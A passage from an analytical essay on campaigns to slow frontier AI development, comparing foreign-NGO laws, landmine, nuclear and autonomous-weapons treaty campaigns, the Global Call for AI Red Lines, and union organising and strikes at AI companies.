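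None of this proves that the letters are useless, because Amnesty often tries to free one person, and a government can release a prisoner without changing a national index. Amnesty cites what former prisoners say about the letters, but that evidence leaves out people who are still in prison or have died, whose experience might be less favourable.

The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. In 2014, according to an article in Public Seminar, Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after a Chinese dissident, and some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing. A mostly Western movement that denounced Chinese AI laboratories could expect a similar response. It would do better with local members, but many governments have made it hard to recruit them.

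### Laws on foreign money and foreign organisations

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires organisations to get the home ministry's permission before accepting foreign donations. Amnesty's Indian branch instead received money from Amnesty in Britain through a company. The government called this evasion, but Amnesty said it had obeyed the law. In September 2020 the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, froze the branch's accounts, and by the end of the month the branch had laid off its staff and stopped work. Amnesty blamed the freeze on its reports about riots in Delhi and abuses in Kashmir. About 100,000 Indians had given the branch money over the previous eight years, and their donations were frozen too. Parliament also tightened the Act that month, forbidding organisations to pass foreign donations on to one another, so a federation can no longer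 fund local Indian groups through a national office.

Under a Chinese law in force since January 2017, a foreign non-governmental organisation that wants an office on the mainland must find an official sponsor and register with the police. It may not engage in political activities or raise money there, and it may not recruit members unless the State Council, China's cabinet, makes an exception. A citizens' movement that lobbies on AI could hardly qualify. Hong Kong used to be the alternative, but Amnesty closed its offices there in 2021 because of the national security law Beijing imposed in 2020.

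Russia cancelled the registration of Amnesty's Moscow office in April 2022. In May 2025 it declared the whole organisation "undesirable", so Russians who take part in its work risk fines and, if they persist, prison. Governments can also act against Amnesty without a special law. Turkey detained the chair and the director of Amnesty's Turkish section in 2017 (Amnesty International, 2020).

American law is much milder, but it affects how a federation can give instructions. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, people who try to influence American policy at the request or under the direction of a "foreign principal" must register with the Justice Department. A foreign principal can be a private organisation as well as a government, so an American chapter that lobbied senators on orders from a London headquarters might have to register. The act has exemptions, including one for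 many people who register as ordinary lobbyists for private clients, and in 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling espionage. It is still safest for the American chapter to decide for itself what to ask for and to keep records showing that it did.

American charities also face limits on lobbying. A charity that chooses the fixed formula may spend on it 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million in total. With a budget of $10 million, that comes to

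$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $425,000 = $650,000.

At most a quarter of this may be spent on urging the general public to lobby. Unpaid volunteers' time does not count towards the limit, which favours a movement that sends its members to see legislators over one that hires lobbyists. Groups that want to spend more can set up a separate organisation, but donations to it are not tax-deductible. English law pushed Amnesty towards a similar split. In 1981 a court refused charitable status to an Amnesty trust, ruling that securing the release of prisoners abroad was a political purpose. The Secretariat now consists of two companies, only one of which is a charity (Amnesty International UK, 2024).

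### A "global" membership without China

A membership body that obeyed these laws would have no organised members in mainland China, one of the two leading AI powers. Its members could put pressure on Congress but not comparable pressure on Beijing, so an American senator could fairly object that the movement would slow down only one side. Amnesty could tolerate this imbalance because a prisoner released in Portugal was free whatever happened in Moscow, but a slowdown in one country may be worth little if the other keeps racing.

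A federation can reduce the problem. If a government blocks foreign money, a self-governing national group can run on local donations, though it gets no help from richer sections. PauseAI is also a federation and could do the same. If a government bans the group, its people can organise abroad, as Hong Kongers did in 2025 when they founded an Amnesty section in exile. Exiles can keep campaigning and advise on what is happening at home. But they would make poor witnesses in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, because the Chinese government regards many of them as enemies.

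Signing up individuals in China through a central office would shift the danger onto them. Under Amnesty's rules, even a million members in China would share at most four votes with international members everywhere else. Such a movement would do better to state how many countries its members come from than to call itself global. It could also ask legislators for restraint that takes effect only when other governments accept the same inspections. That would answer the senator's objection even if the movement had no Chinese members.

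Lotteries have been better than membership at including people from China. The 2021 Global Assembly had 18 Chinese members because it invited individuals to a temporary discussion of climate change and didn't ask them to join a campaign. An assembly on AI might also be able to include Chinese members if it stayed separate from the movement that lobbied for its conclusions. Its organisers would still need local partners willing to recruit for a subject that both governments treat as a national security matter.

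## Treaty campaigns against landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

A movement without members in China has little influence over the Chinese government. Campaigners against particular weapons have faced a similar problem for thirty years, because the United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons. Coalitions of civil-society groups did much to bring about both treaties. A third coalition has spent 13 years seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. All three coalitions consist of organisations such as charities, churches and doctors' associations. People take part through groups they already belong to, so the coalitions never had to recruit millions of individuals.

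### Landmines

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Within five years it had more than 1,000 member groups in about 60 countries. Its coordinator, Jody Williams, had hardly any staff and did much of the work from her home in Vermont, by phone, fax and email. The centre could stay small because each group raised its own money and lobbied its own government, and because their common demand for a total ban was easy to remember.

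Much of the evidence against landmines came from people who treated the wounded or cleared the mines. Red Cross surgeons published figures on the injuries they operated on, and deminers reported how long mines stayed live in fields and paths after a war. In 1991 human rights investigators working with doctors estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. This evidence showed the suffering mines caused, but not whether armies could do without them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addressed that question in 1996 through a retired British brigadier, who examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found that anti-personnel mines had done little to decide them. Dozens of officers endorsed his conclusion. An AI campaign would need a similar answer to the claim that China will win if America slows down, and it would be more persuasive coming from generals than from activists.

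The usual forum for a ban on landmines was the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every state has to agree, and the states that used mines most would not. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them in October 1996. At the end of a 50-state conference in Ottawa, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Small and middle-sized countries led the drafting, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes at the final talks in Oslo. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, failed to win enough support and did not sign.

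Campaigners also watched the treaty's wording. An earlier CCW text had defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approached or touched it. That definition would have let an army keep a mine by claiming it was primarily designed for something else, so the negotiators in Oslo dropped "primarily".

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the landmine treaty. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Global Rift also credits the treaty with making mines shameful, so that for years even the major countries outside it largely avoided using them. This overstates the restraint of Russia, which laid mines in Chechnya, and of India and Pakistan, which mined their border in 2001 and 2002. The claim fits the United States better, but it had already suspended exports of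 these mines in 1992, so public feeling probably had some influence before there was a treaty.

The treaty had 166 parties in December 2025, according to the *Major Findings* (2025) of Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's yearly research report. Lebanon has joined since. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, citing the security situation in their region, and 162 countries remain. Ukraine has announced that it is suspending the treaty during the war with Russia, which the treaty does not allow. Because members gave up mines whether or not their neighbours did, the treaty was quick to negotiate, but it restrained Russia's neighbours and not Russia. An AI treaty with the same design would come under the same strain as soon as an outsider seemed close to building a decisive AI system.

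The ICBL has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. Its latest report counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2025, a five-year high, and found that Ukraine, as well as Russia, had used mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Governments such as Norway and Canada have helped to pay for this research, which Amnesty's rules would forbid. Government funding poses less risk to the credibility of this research than it would to that of AI research, because journalists and other aid groups can check many of the findings in a minefield or a hospital.

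### Nuclear weapons

Australian doctors started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007 and modelled it on the landmine campaign. Diplomats usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, and the nuclear powers had most of the experts on that subject. ICAN and friendly governments asked instead what a bomb would do to a city and who would treat the survivors' burns. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, relief agencies testified that nobody could provide adequate help after a nuclear explosion. Countries without nuclear weapons could now claim an interest of their own, since fallout and crop failures would affect them too.

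These countries took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the talks. It attended partly because a petition with more than 40,000 signatures had led its parliament to press for attendance, but the petition did not win the government's support for the treaty.

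The nuclear weapons ban treaty came into force in 2021, and 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). By the autumn of 2025, 74 had fully joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of NATO.

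ICAN tries to influence these governments through their legislators. Well over a thousand have signed its parliamentary pledge to work for their country's signature and ratification of the treaty. Anthony Albanese, who signed it, persuaded the Australian Labor Party in 2018 to promise to join the treaty once in government. He has been prime minister since 2022, and Australia has still not joined. Signing the pledge carries almost no political risk for an opposition politician, who faces objections from allies and defence officials only in office. The pledge does at least give campaigners a written promise to quote at the next election.

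Cities can sign a separate appeal asking their national governments to join the treaty. Los Angeles, Washington, Paris and Berlin have signed, on the reasonable ground that nuclear missiles are aimed at cities. But city councils don't make defence policy, and the US, French and German governments have not changed their positions.

Banks and pension funds are ICAN's third target. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation and ICAN member, publishes lists of the companies that make nuclear weapons and the institutions that finance them. In 2018 ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in these companies. Other investors can buy the shares, and the companies' main customers are governments, so production continues. Frontier AI companies may be more vulnerable to divestment because they need outside capital to keep growing, though funds that sell on principle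 can still find buyers who expect large profits.

### Whether stigma works without the main powers

Supporters of the nuclear ban argue that a treaty can change the behaviour of states that never sign it. Once most of the world has outlawed a weapon, officials have to defend owning it, investors grow wary and allies become reluctant to host it. Opponents reply that the ban does not bind the states that have nuclear weapons. None of the owners of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads has joined, and the United States, Britain and France announced in 2017 that they never intended to. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Stigma also puts the most pressure on democracies, where campaigners can organise and newspapers can criticise the government, so it could weaken one side of a rivalry more than the other.

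Shame is a penalty, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, and it works only if it hurts a country more than giving up the weapon would. Most armies lost little by giving up mines, so a little shame was enough. When the war in Ukraine made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours, it was no longer enough, even for countries that had already joined the mine ban treaty. Nuclear-armed governments believe that their survival may depend on their weapons. If the US and Chinese governments come to think of advanced AI in the same way, shame alone is unlikely to stop them.

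At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it. The states that carried out most of the tests are outside the treaty and have no duty under it to contribute.

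### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, with Jody Williams among its founders. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons the following year at the CCW, the forum that the landmine campaigners had abandoned. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 the UN's secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026.

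By then support was broad. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiators to produce a draft treaty within a year. A Peruvian ambassador proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028, and a clear majority backed it when the CCW's review conference met in November. Løvold, who favours binding rules, followed the text through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

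1. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
2. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone at the talks seemed to understand.
4. At about two on Saturday morning the draft proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would bind anyone.
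5. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final decision gives governments two years to draw up rules, which could be binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Russia had objected even to the word "negotiate", and the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to diplomats cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The states that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

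Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The campaigners are closer to the truth, because any one of the 128 parties can block binding rules again in 2028. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, so they would probably have won under the rules used in Oslo, which required a two-thirds majority (86 of 128). They could still leave and write a treaty elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join it.

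### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never do with them, and to have strong enforcement in place by then. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The Global Call accepts only signatories "of significant standing or achievement", whereas anyone can sign the Statement on Superintelligence, a separate appeal for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans.

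That makes the Global Call a poor measure of what the public wants, but it has brought together signatories whom a mass movement would struggle to recruit. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Signing an open letter doesn't require membership, so the format avoids most of the legal obstacles that keep foreign movements out of China.

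The organisers list examples of red lines but endorse none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They argue that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that rival states can agree on. One example is a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, but states in Geneva could not agree even to negotiate it. Another is a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that the United States and China have already accepted. These examples suggest that rivals agree most easily to give up things that neither wants to do.

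By early December 2026 governments had reached no agreement of the kind the Global Call demanded, although the Call had support inside the UN. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later he wrote that self-regulation by the companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

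Two of the signatories, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that month (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). It argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Üzümcü's old organisation oversees, is a more encouraging precedent than either the landmine or the nuclear ban. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, inspectors visit chemical plants, and by 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But the negotiations took more than a decade, and they succeeded only after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed with each other to destroy most of their stocks. Syria went on using chemical weapons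 after it joined. The convention is good evidence that rival states can verify a ban they want, but weaker evidence that campaigners can persuade them to support one.

### What a ban on dangerous AI could cover

Every country that joins the landmine treaty makes its own fields safer, whatever other countries do. Some red lines for AI would work the same way. A country can ban chatbots from posing as humans, or its own police from running mass surveillance, and its citizens benefit even if no other country does the same.

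A ban on developing dangerous systems is different, because most of the development takes place in the United States and China. Suppose that each of these two has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that each of 100 other countries has a 0.01 per cent chance, all independent of one another. The total risk is

1 − 0.9² × 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19.8 per cent.

If the 100 other countries sign a treaty that removes their entire share of the risk, the risk falls to 19 per cent. If only the two leaders sign, it falls to about 1 per cent. A campaign that judges treaties by the number of signatures would prefer the first, even though it leaves the risk much higher.

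A ban must also define what it prohibits in terms that people can apply. A soldier can tell whether a device explodes when someone steps on it, but finding out whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission requires testing, with all the difficulties the UN panel described. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to measure but, as Leicht objected, soon goes out of date. The most practical thing to ban may be something physical, such as a very large data centre, which inspectors can find and count even if they cannot easily see what it is being used for.

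Victims helped the landmine and nuclear campaigns because they could describe to diplomats what had happened to them. Campaigners on AI can already bring victims to a parliament, such as people defrauded with cloned voices. Their stories support rules against fraud more directly than they support a halt to frontier development, where the worst harm has not happened yet. Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before any army had used it on a large scale, as when the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995. But people could easily picture that injury, and few armies had much invested in the weapon.

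An AI treaty would also need governments willing to lead, as Canada did on mines and Austria on nuclear weapons. Some middle-sized countries have leverage over AI that they never had over missiles. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI systems use. But the Netherlands cast the only vote against the nuclear ban, and South Korea resisted binding rules in Geneva. Both rely on the United States for their defence. The governments most willing to lead control less of what AI developers need, so campaigners may achieve more by persuading the Netherlands and South Korea than by collecting a dozen more signatures from countries that already agree.

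## Trade unions and strikes by the people who build AI

AI developers need skilled staff as well as chips, and staff can refuse to work. A trade union bargains with employers on behalf of its members, and its strongest means of pressure is a strike. The assemblies, panels and treaty campaigns could not apply similar pressure, because none of them supplied anything that a company or government needed every day.

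### How a strike bargains

Take 10,000 workers who want a contract that would cost their employer $300 million, and whose strike would cost it $10 million a day in lost profit. If the employer expects them to stay out for more than 30 days, it saves money by signing at once. If it expects them to give up sooner, it saves money by waiting. Strikers still have to pay rent, so unions build up a strike fund in advance. A fund of $60 million that pays each striker $100 a day lasts

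$60 million / (10,000 × $100) = 60 days,

and waiting that long would cost the employer $600 million, twice the price of the contract. An employer who knows this will probably sign before anyone stops work. With a fund of only $20 million, the employer could wait for the money to run out at a cost of $200 million.

Replacements weaken a strike. If managers and new recruits can do half the work, each day costs the employer only $5 million, and a 60-day strike costs no more than the contract. Other unions can strengthen a strike, for example when lorry drivers refuse to deliver to the factory. Unions deter free-riding by fining or expelling members who work during a strike, the kind of penalty Olson described. When the two sides settle, they sign a contract that the workers can enforce before an arbitrator or a court.

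A petition does not cost the employer money each day, as a strike can, but it shows how many employees object. That can be enough if the employer fears they will leave. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. The employees could not enforce it because Google had never put it in a contract with them.

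### The Writers Guild of America

About 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, from 2 May to 27 September 2023. They feared that studios would have AI draft scripts and then pay writers less to polish them. Before the strike, the studios had offered only annual meetings about the technology. Drivers in the Teamsters union refused to cross the writers' picket lines. In July the actors also went on strike, which stopped most productions that already had scripts.

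The guild valued the final contract at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. Shared equally, the difference is

($233 million − $86 million) / 11,500 ≈ $12,800

per writer per year, or about $38,000 over the three years of the contract. A writer who would have earned more than that during the strike lost money by it, at least until the next contract.

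Under the contract, AI output does not count as a script or as source material, so a studio cannot use it to cut a writer's pay or credit. Studios must disclose any AI-generated text they give to writers, and cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The two sides left open whether anyone could train AI models on the writers' scripts.

That question caused trouble in late 2024, when *The Atlantic* reported that AI companhad trained models on dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes. The guild urged the studios, which own most of the scripts, to sue. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, but in December Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI. The rules on pay and credit seem to have held up better, although writers can hardly enforce the disclosure rule unless they find out that a studio has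 broken it. The guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, mainly because studios were making fewer shows. The contract controlled how studios used writers but could not oblige studios to hire them. It ran only until May 2026, so the guild had to bargain over AI again within three years.

### Port workers and seafarers

Seafarers are in a weak position to strike. A shipowner can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia, hire a crew from the Philippines, and replace anyone who complains at the next port. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which unions of dockers and seafarers founded in 1896, has campaigned against these "flags of convenience" since 1948. Its method relies on port workers, whom a shipowner cannot replace so easily:

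1. An ITF inspector boards a ship in port and compares the crew's pay with the federation's standard.
2. If the pay is too low, the inspector asks the owner to sign an ITF agreement and pay what the crew should have earned.
3. If the owner refuses, dockers may decline to load or unload the ship, in countries where the law allows it.

An idle ship might cost its owner $20,000 a day, so an owner who owes the crew $60,000 saves money by paying within three days. Shipowners eventually preferred to negotiate as a group with the ITF. In 2000 the ITF and an association of maritime employers agreed on pay for crews of many nationalities, and since 2003 they have negotiated regularly in the International Bargaining Forum. This is one of the few cases in which unions have set pay across borders.

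The dockers also gained, because later agreements limited when seafarers could do dockers' work, such as securing cargo. The unions did not always agree, since those in the Philippines and India feared that shipowners would hire fewer of their members if pay rose too far. The federation had to settle on a standard that the poorer countries' unions could accept. A union of AI workers across countries would face a similar dispute if a slowdown eliminated jobs in one country and protected them in another.

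### The research stoppage at MIT

On 4 March 1969, scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped their research for a day to discuss the misuse of science. Graduate students proposed the stoppage, and about 50 faculty members, including the heads of the physics, chemistry and biology departments, signed a statement in support. They called on scientists to turn from military technology to environmental and social problems. They also opposed a planned anti-missile system, the growth of the nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons. Many scientists at MIT kept working that day, but researchers at other universities held similar events.

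The stoppage put little economic pressure on anyone, because a laboratory can easily make up one lost day. Ten days later President Nixon announced a revised anti-missile system, which survived a tied Senate vote in August. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems by treaty in 1972, much more because of the arms race than because of the protest at MIT. After further protests, MIT gave up its missile-guidance laboratory in 1973, but the laboratory continued the work independently.

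The lasting result was the Union of Concerned Scientists, the name the faculty members behind the statement had given themselves. Some of them kept meeting, and in the early 1970s they examined the emergency cooling systems of nuclear reactors and challenged the government's assurances at long public hearings. Despite its name, the group does not bargain with employers, and non-scientists can support it. It has lasted more than half a century by producing technical analysis and using it to lobby. AI researchers who stopped work for a day could probably do more by starting such a group than by delaying a model.

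### A letter to Washington and a call to resign

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (The Next Web, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They mainly feared that AI systems would speed up AI research until people could no longer understand or control the results. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 by 2 August. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, so some people evidently thought signing could harm them.

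Others had little to fear, because their employers agreed with them. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore better evidence that managers and staff agreed than that staff pressured managers.

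The Next Web collected three objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the company heads, "They could just stop." Others suspected the large companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller rivals. Sinofsky's objection is too simple if the race is a stag hunt, since a company that stops alone gives up its lead and may not slow the others. But it applies to steps a company can take alone without losing much, such as admitting outside inspectors. The signatories did not threaten to do anything if the government ignored them.

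An earlier letter on military AI came closer to union organising. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed it after Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The signatories wanted staff at each company to know where the others stood. Conditional cooperators, who will act only if others do, need that assurance, but a colleague who disapproves of a contract may still agree to work on it.

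Yoshua Bengio went further and urged employees who prioritised safety to leave. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of 8 October, argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and that governments would not regulate in time. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before and described colleagues who kept their heads down because they thought the race would happen anyway. Coxon had previously left OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Bengio invited people to join organisations such as LawZero, his own non-profit in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He therefore had an interest in recruiting them, although he had warned about the danger for years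 before making the offer.

Resignations by themselves would slow a company very little. If 100 of its 1,000 researchers leave and the company replaces them at a steady rate over six months, it is short of 5 per cent of its researchers on average, and loses

0.05 × 6 months = 0.3 months,

or about nine days. The 100 who leave would also be the most worried, so the company would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous release. Bengio acknowledged that employees inside have more information and resources than the public does. His case is much stronger for researchers who would do useful safety work elsewhere, or who could tell legislators what they had seen, than for those who would simply stop.

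### Unions at AI companies

The most advanced attempt to unionise is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted in a ballot there supported seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Recognition means the employer agrees to bargain with a union. Only people who had already joined the CWU took part, so the ballot is a poor guide to what the whole office wants. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked to represent about 1,000 people and gave Google ten working days to agree (Fortune, 2026).

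The campaign is mainly about military work. Employees want Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, and to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and have considered "research strikes", according to the news site Spill. None of these demands is for a slowdown, though a right to refuse work could protect a researcher who thought an experiment too dangerous.

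Google refused to recognise the unions on 20 May but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service (Muvija M, Reuters, 2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a binding ballot. A CWU official said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). By 1 December campaigners expected a vote among about 1,200 people (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

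A ballot could take a while and might fail. In June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) denied the CWU recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, more than a year after the union applied. Staff at the games company Rockstar voted against a recognition deal in November, days after the release of *Grand Theft Auto VI* (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). But campaigners at Google have one new advantage, unions' legal right to enter workplaces. Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

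Even a successful ballot might not give DeepMind's staff a say over military contracts. Google described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). These are the only subjects that British law obliges an employer to discuss after compulsory recognition. Publicity has led the company to reconsider its limits on criticism by staff. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over military work, published the clause in her contract that barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reports that the company now plans to amend such clauses, including those in existing contracts. That would also matter for safety, because a researcher who may not criticise an employer can hardly warn legislators about it.

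American technology workers have less experience of unions, and only 3.7 per cent of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one. An anonymous DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that the risk of extinction might prompt American staff to organise, as military contracts had in London, and that some people at Anthropic were interested in doing so. This evidence is thin because it comes from one campaigner at a rival company.

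### How much leverage AI researchers have

*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a union across AI companies. Few people can build AI, so if they all stopped work, they could slow every company at once, even if managers objected. The post also argues that unions have long made workplaces safer and protected people who report dangers.

Some readers replied that AI staff might want to go faster than their managers, because they enjoy the work, own shares or fear losing their jobs in a pause. Others noted that workers usually organise against dangers to themselves and seldom against harm to the public, such as carbon pollution. The author answered that unions have often slowed or stopped work and that none, to the author's knowledge, had tried to speed it up. That record comes mostly from jobs where accidents hurt the workers first, so it is weak evidence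 about researchers who own part of their company.

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 support both sides. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and the board reinstated him within five days. This shows that the staff of an AI company can overrule its directors. But Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, they hoped to sell shares at a high price, and they used their power against a board whose duty was to the company's charitable mission rather than its investors. Employees who demanded a pause would have no comparable offer from a rival, and the pause would probably reduce the value of their shares.

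High pay makes it easier for AI researchers to strike and harder for them to resign. A researcher with savings can go without wages for longer than a dockworker can. But AI companies give much of the pay as shares that vest in stages, and employees who resign lose their unvested shares, which for some are worth millions of dollars. Foreign employees who resign may also lose the right to stay in the country.

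The company can use AI to reduce the damage from a strike. Willison reported in August that Anthropic produced 80 per cent of its code with its own tool, and the company put the share above 90 per cent in September. People still decide what to build and check the results, so the company could not dismiss nine in ten of its engineers. For now, AI may increase the engineers' leverage. If 100 engineers produce what 500 used to, a strike by ten of them removes output that once took 50, unless their colleagues can also direct the AI systems the strikers leave idle. The leverage will shrink as AI takes over more of the directing and checking. DeepMind employees gave Steinhorn this reason for organising now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

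A strike at one company has limited effect if its rivals keep working. If the leading company is one month ahead of the next, a two-month strike there delays the most advanced AI by only one month, because the runner-up then takes the lead. A strike at any other company might not delay it at all. This is the strongest argument for a union across companies, but it also means that one that covers only some of them would disappoint its members.

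A pause is also an awkward demand for a strike. An employer can end a pay strike by raising pay, but researchers who refuse to improve AI systems until those systems are safe may be refusing to do their jobs for years. A company could more easily accept narrower demands, such as outside testing before each release, protection for people who report dangers, or a right to move to safety research.

Employees could prepare a more serious threat, mass resignation, by signing a conditional pledge. Each would promise to resign if the company crossed a specified line and at least, say, 300 colleagues had made the same promise. A third party could keep the names secret and tell the company only the total. Nobody would have to risk leaving alone, which solves the assurance problem. The line is difficult to choose, because the company will deny having crossed a vague one and can stay just on the permitted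 side of a precise one.

### What the law allows

American law protects most private employees who strike over pay and working conditions, but lets the employer hire permanent replacements for them. Managers and supervisors have no such protection, which could exclude many team leaders at an AI company. Employers do not have to bargain over the basic direction of the business, and a union may not strike to make them do so. Deciding whether to build a more powerful model would very likely fall under this rule. Employers can generally fire people who stop work to demand a law from Congress, which their employer cannot grant.

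The rules on sympathy strikes are also strict. An American union may not call a strike at a neutral company to put pressure on a different one. In 1980 dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this was an illegal boycott. Some commenters on the forum post hoped that workers in the chip supply chain could slow AI down. In the United States, a union that organised those workers to boycott OpenAI or Google would probably break this rule.

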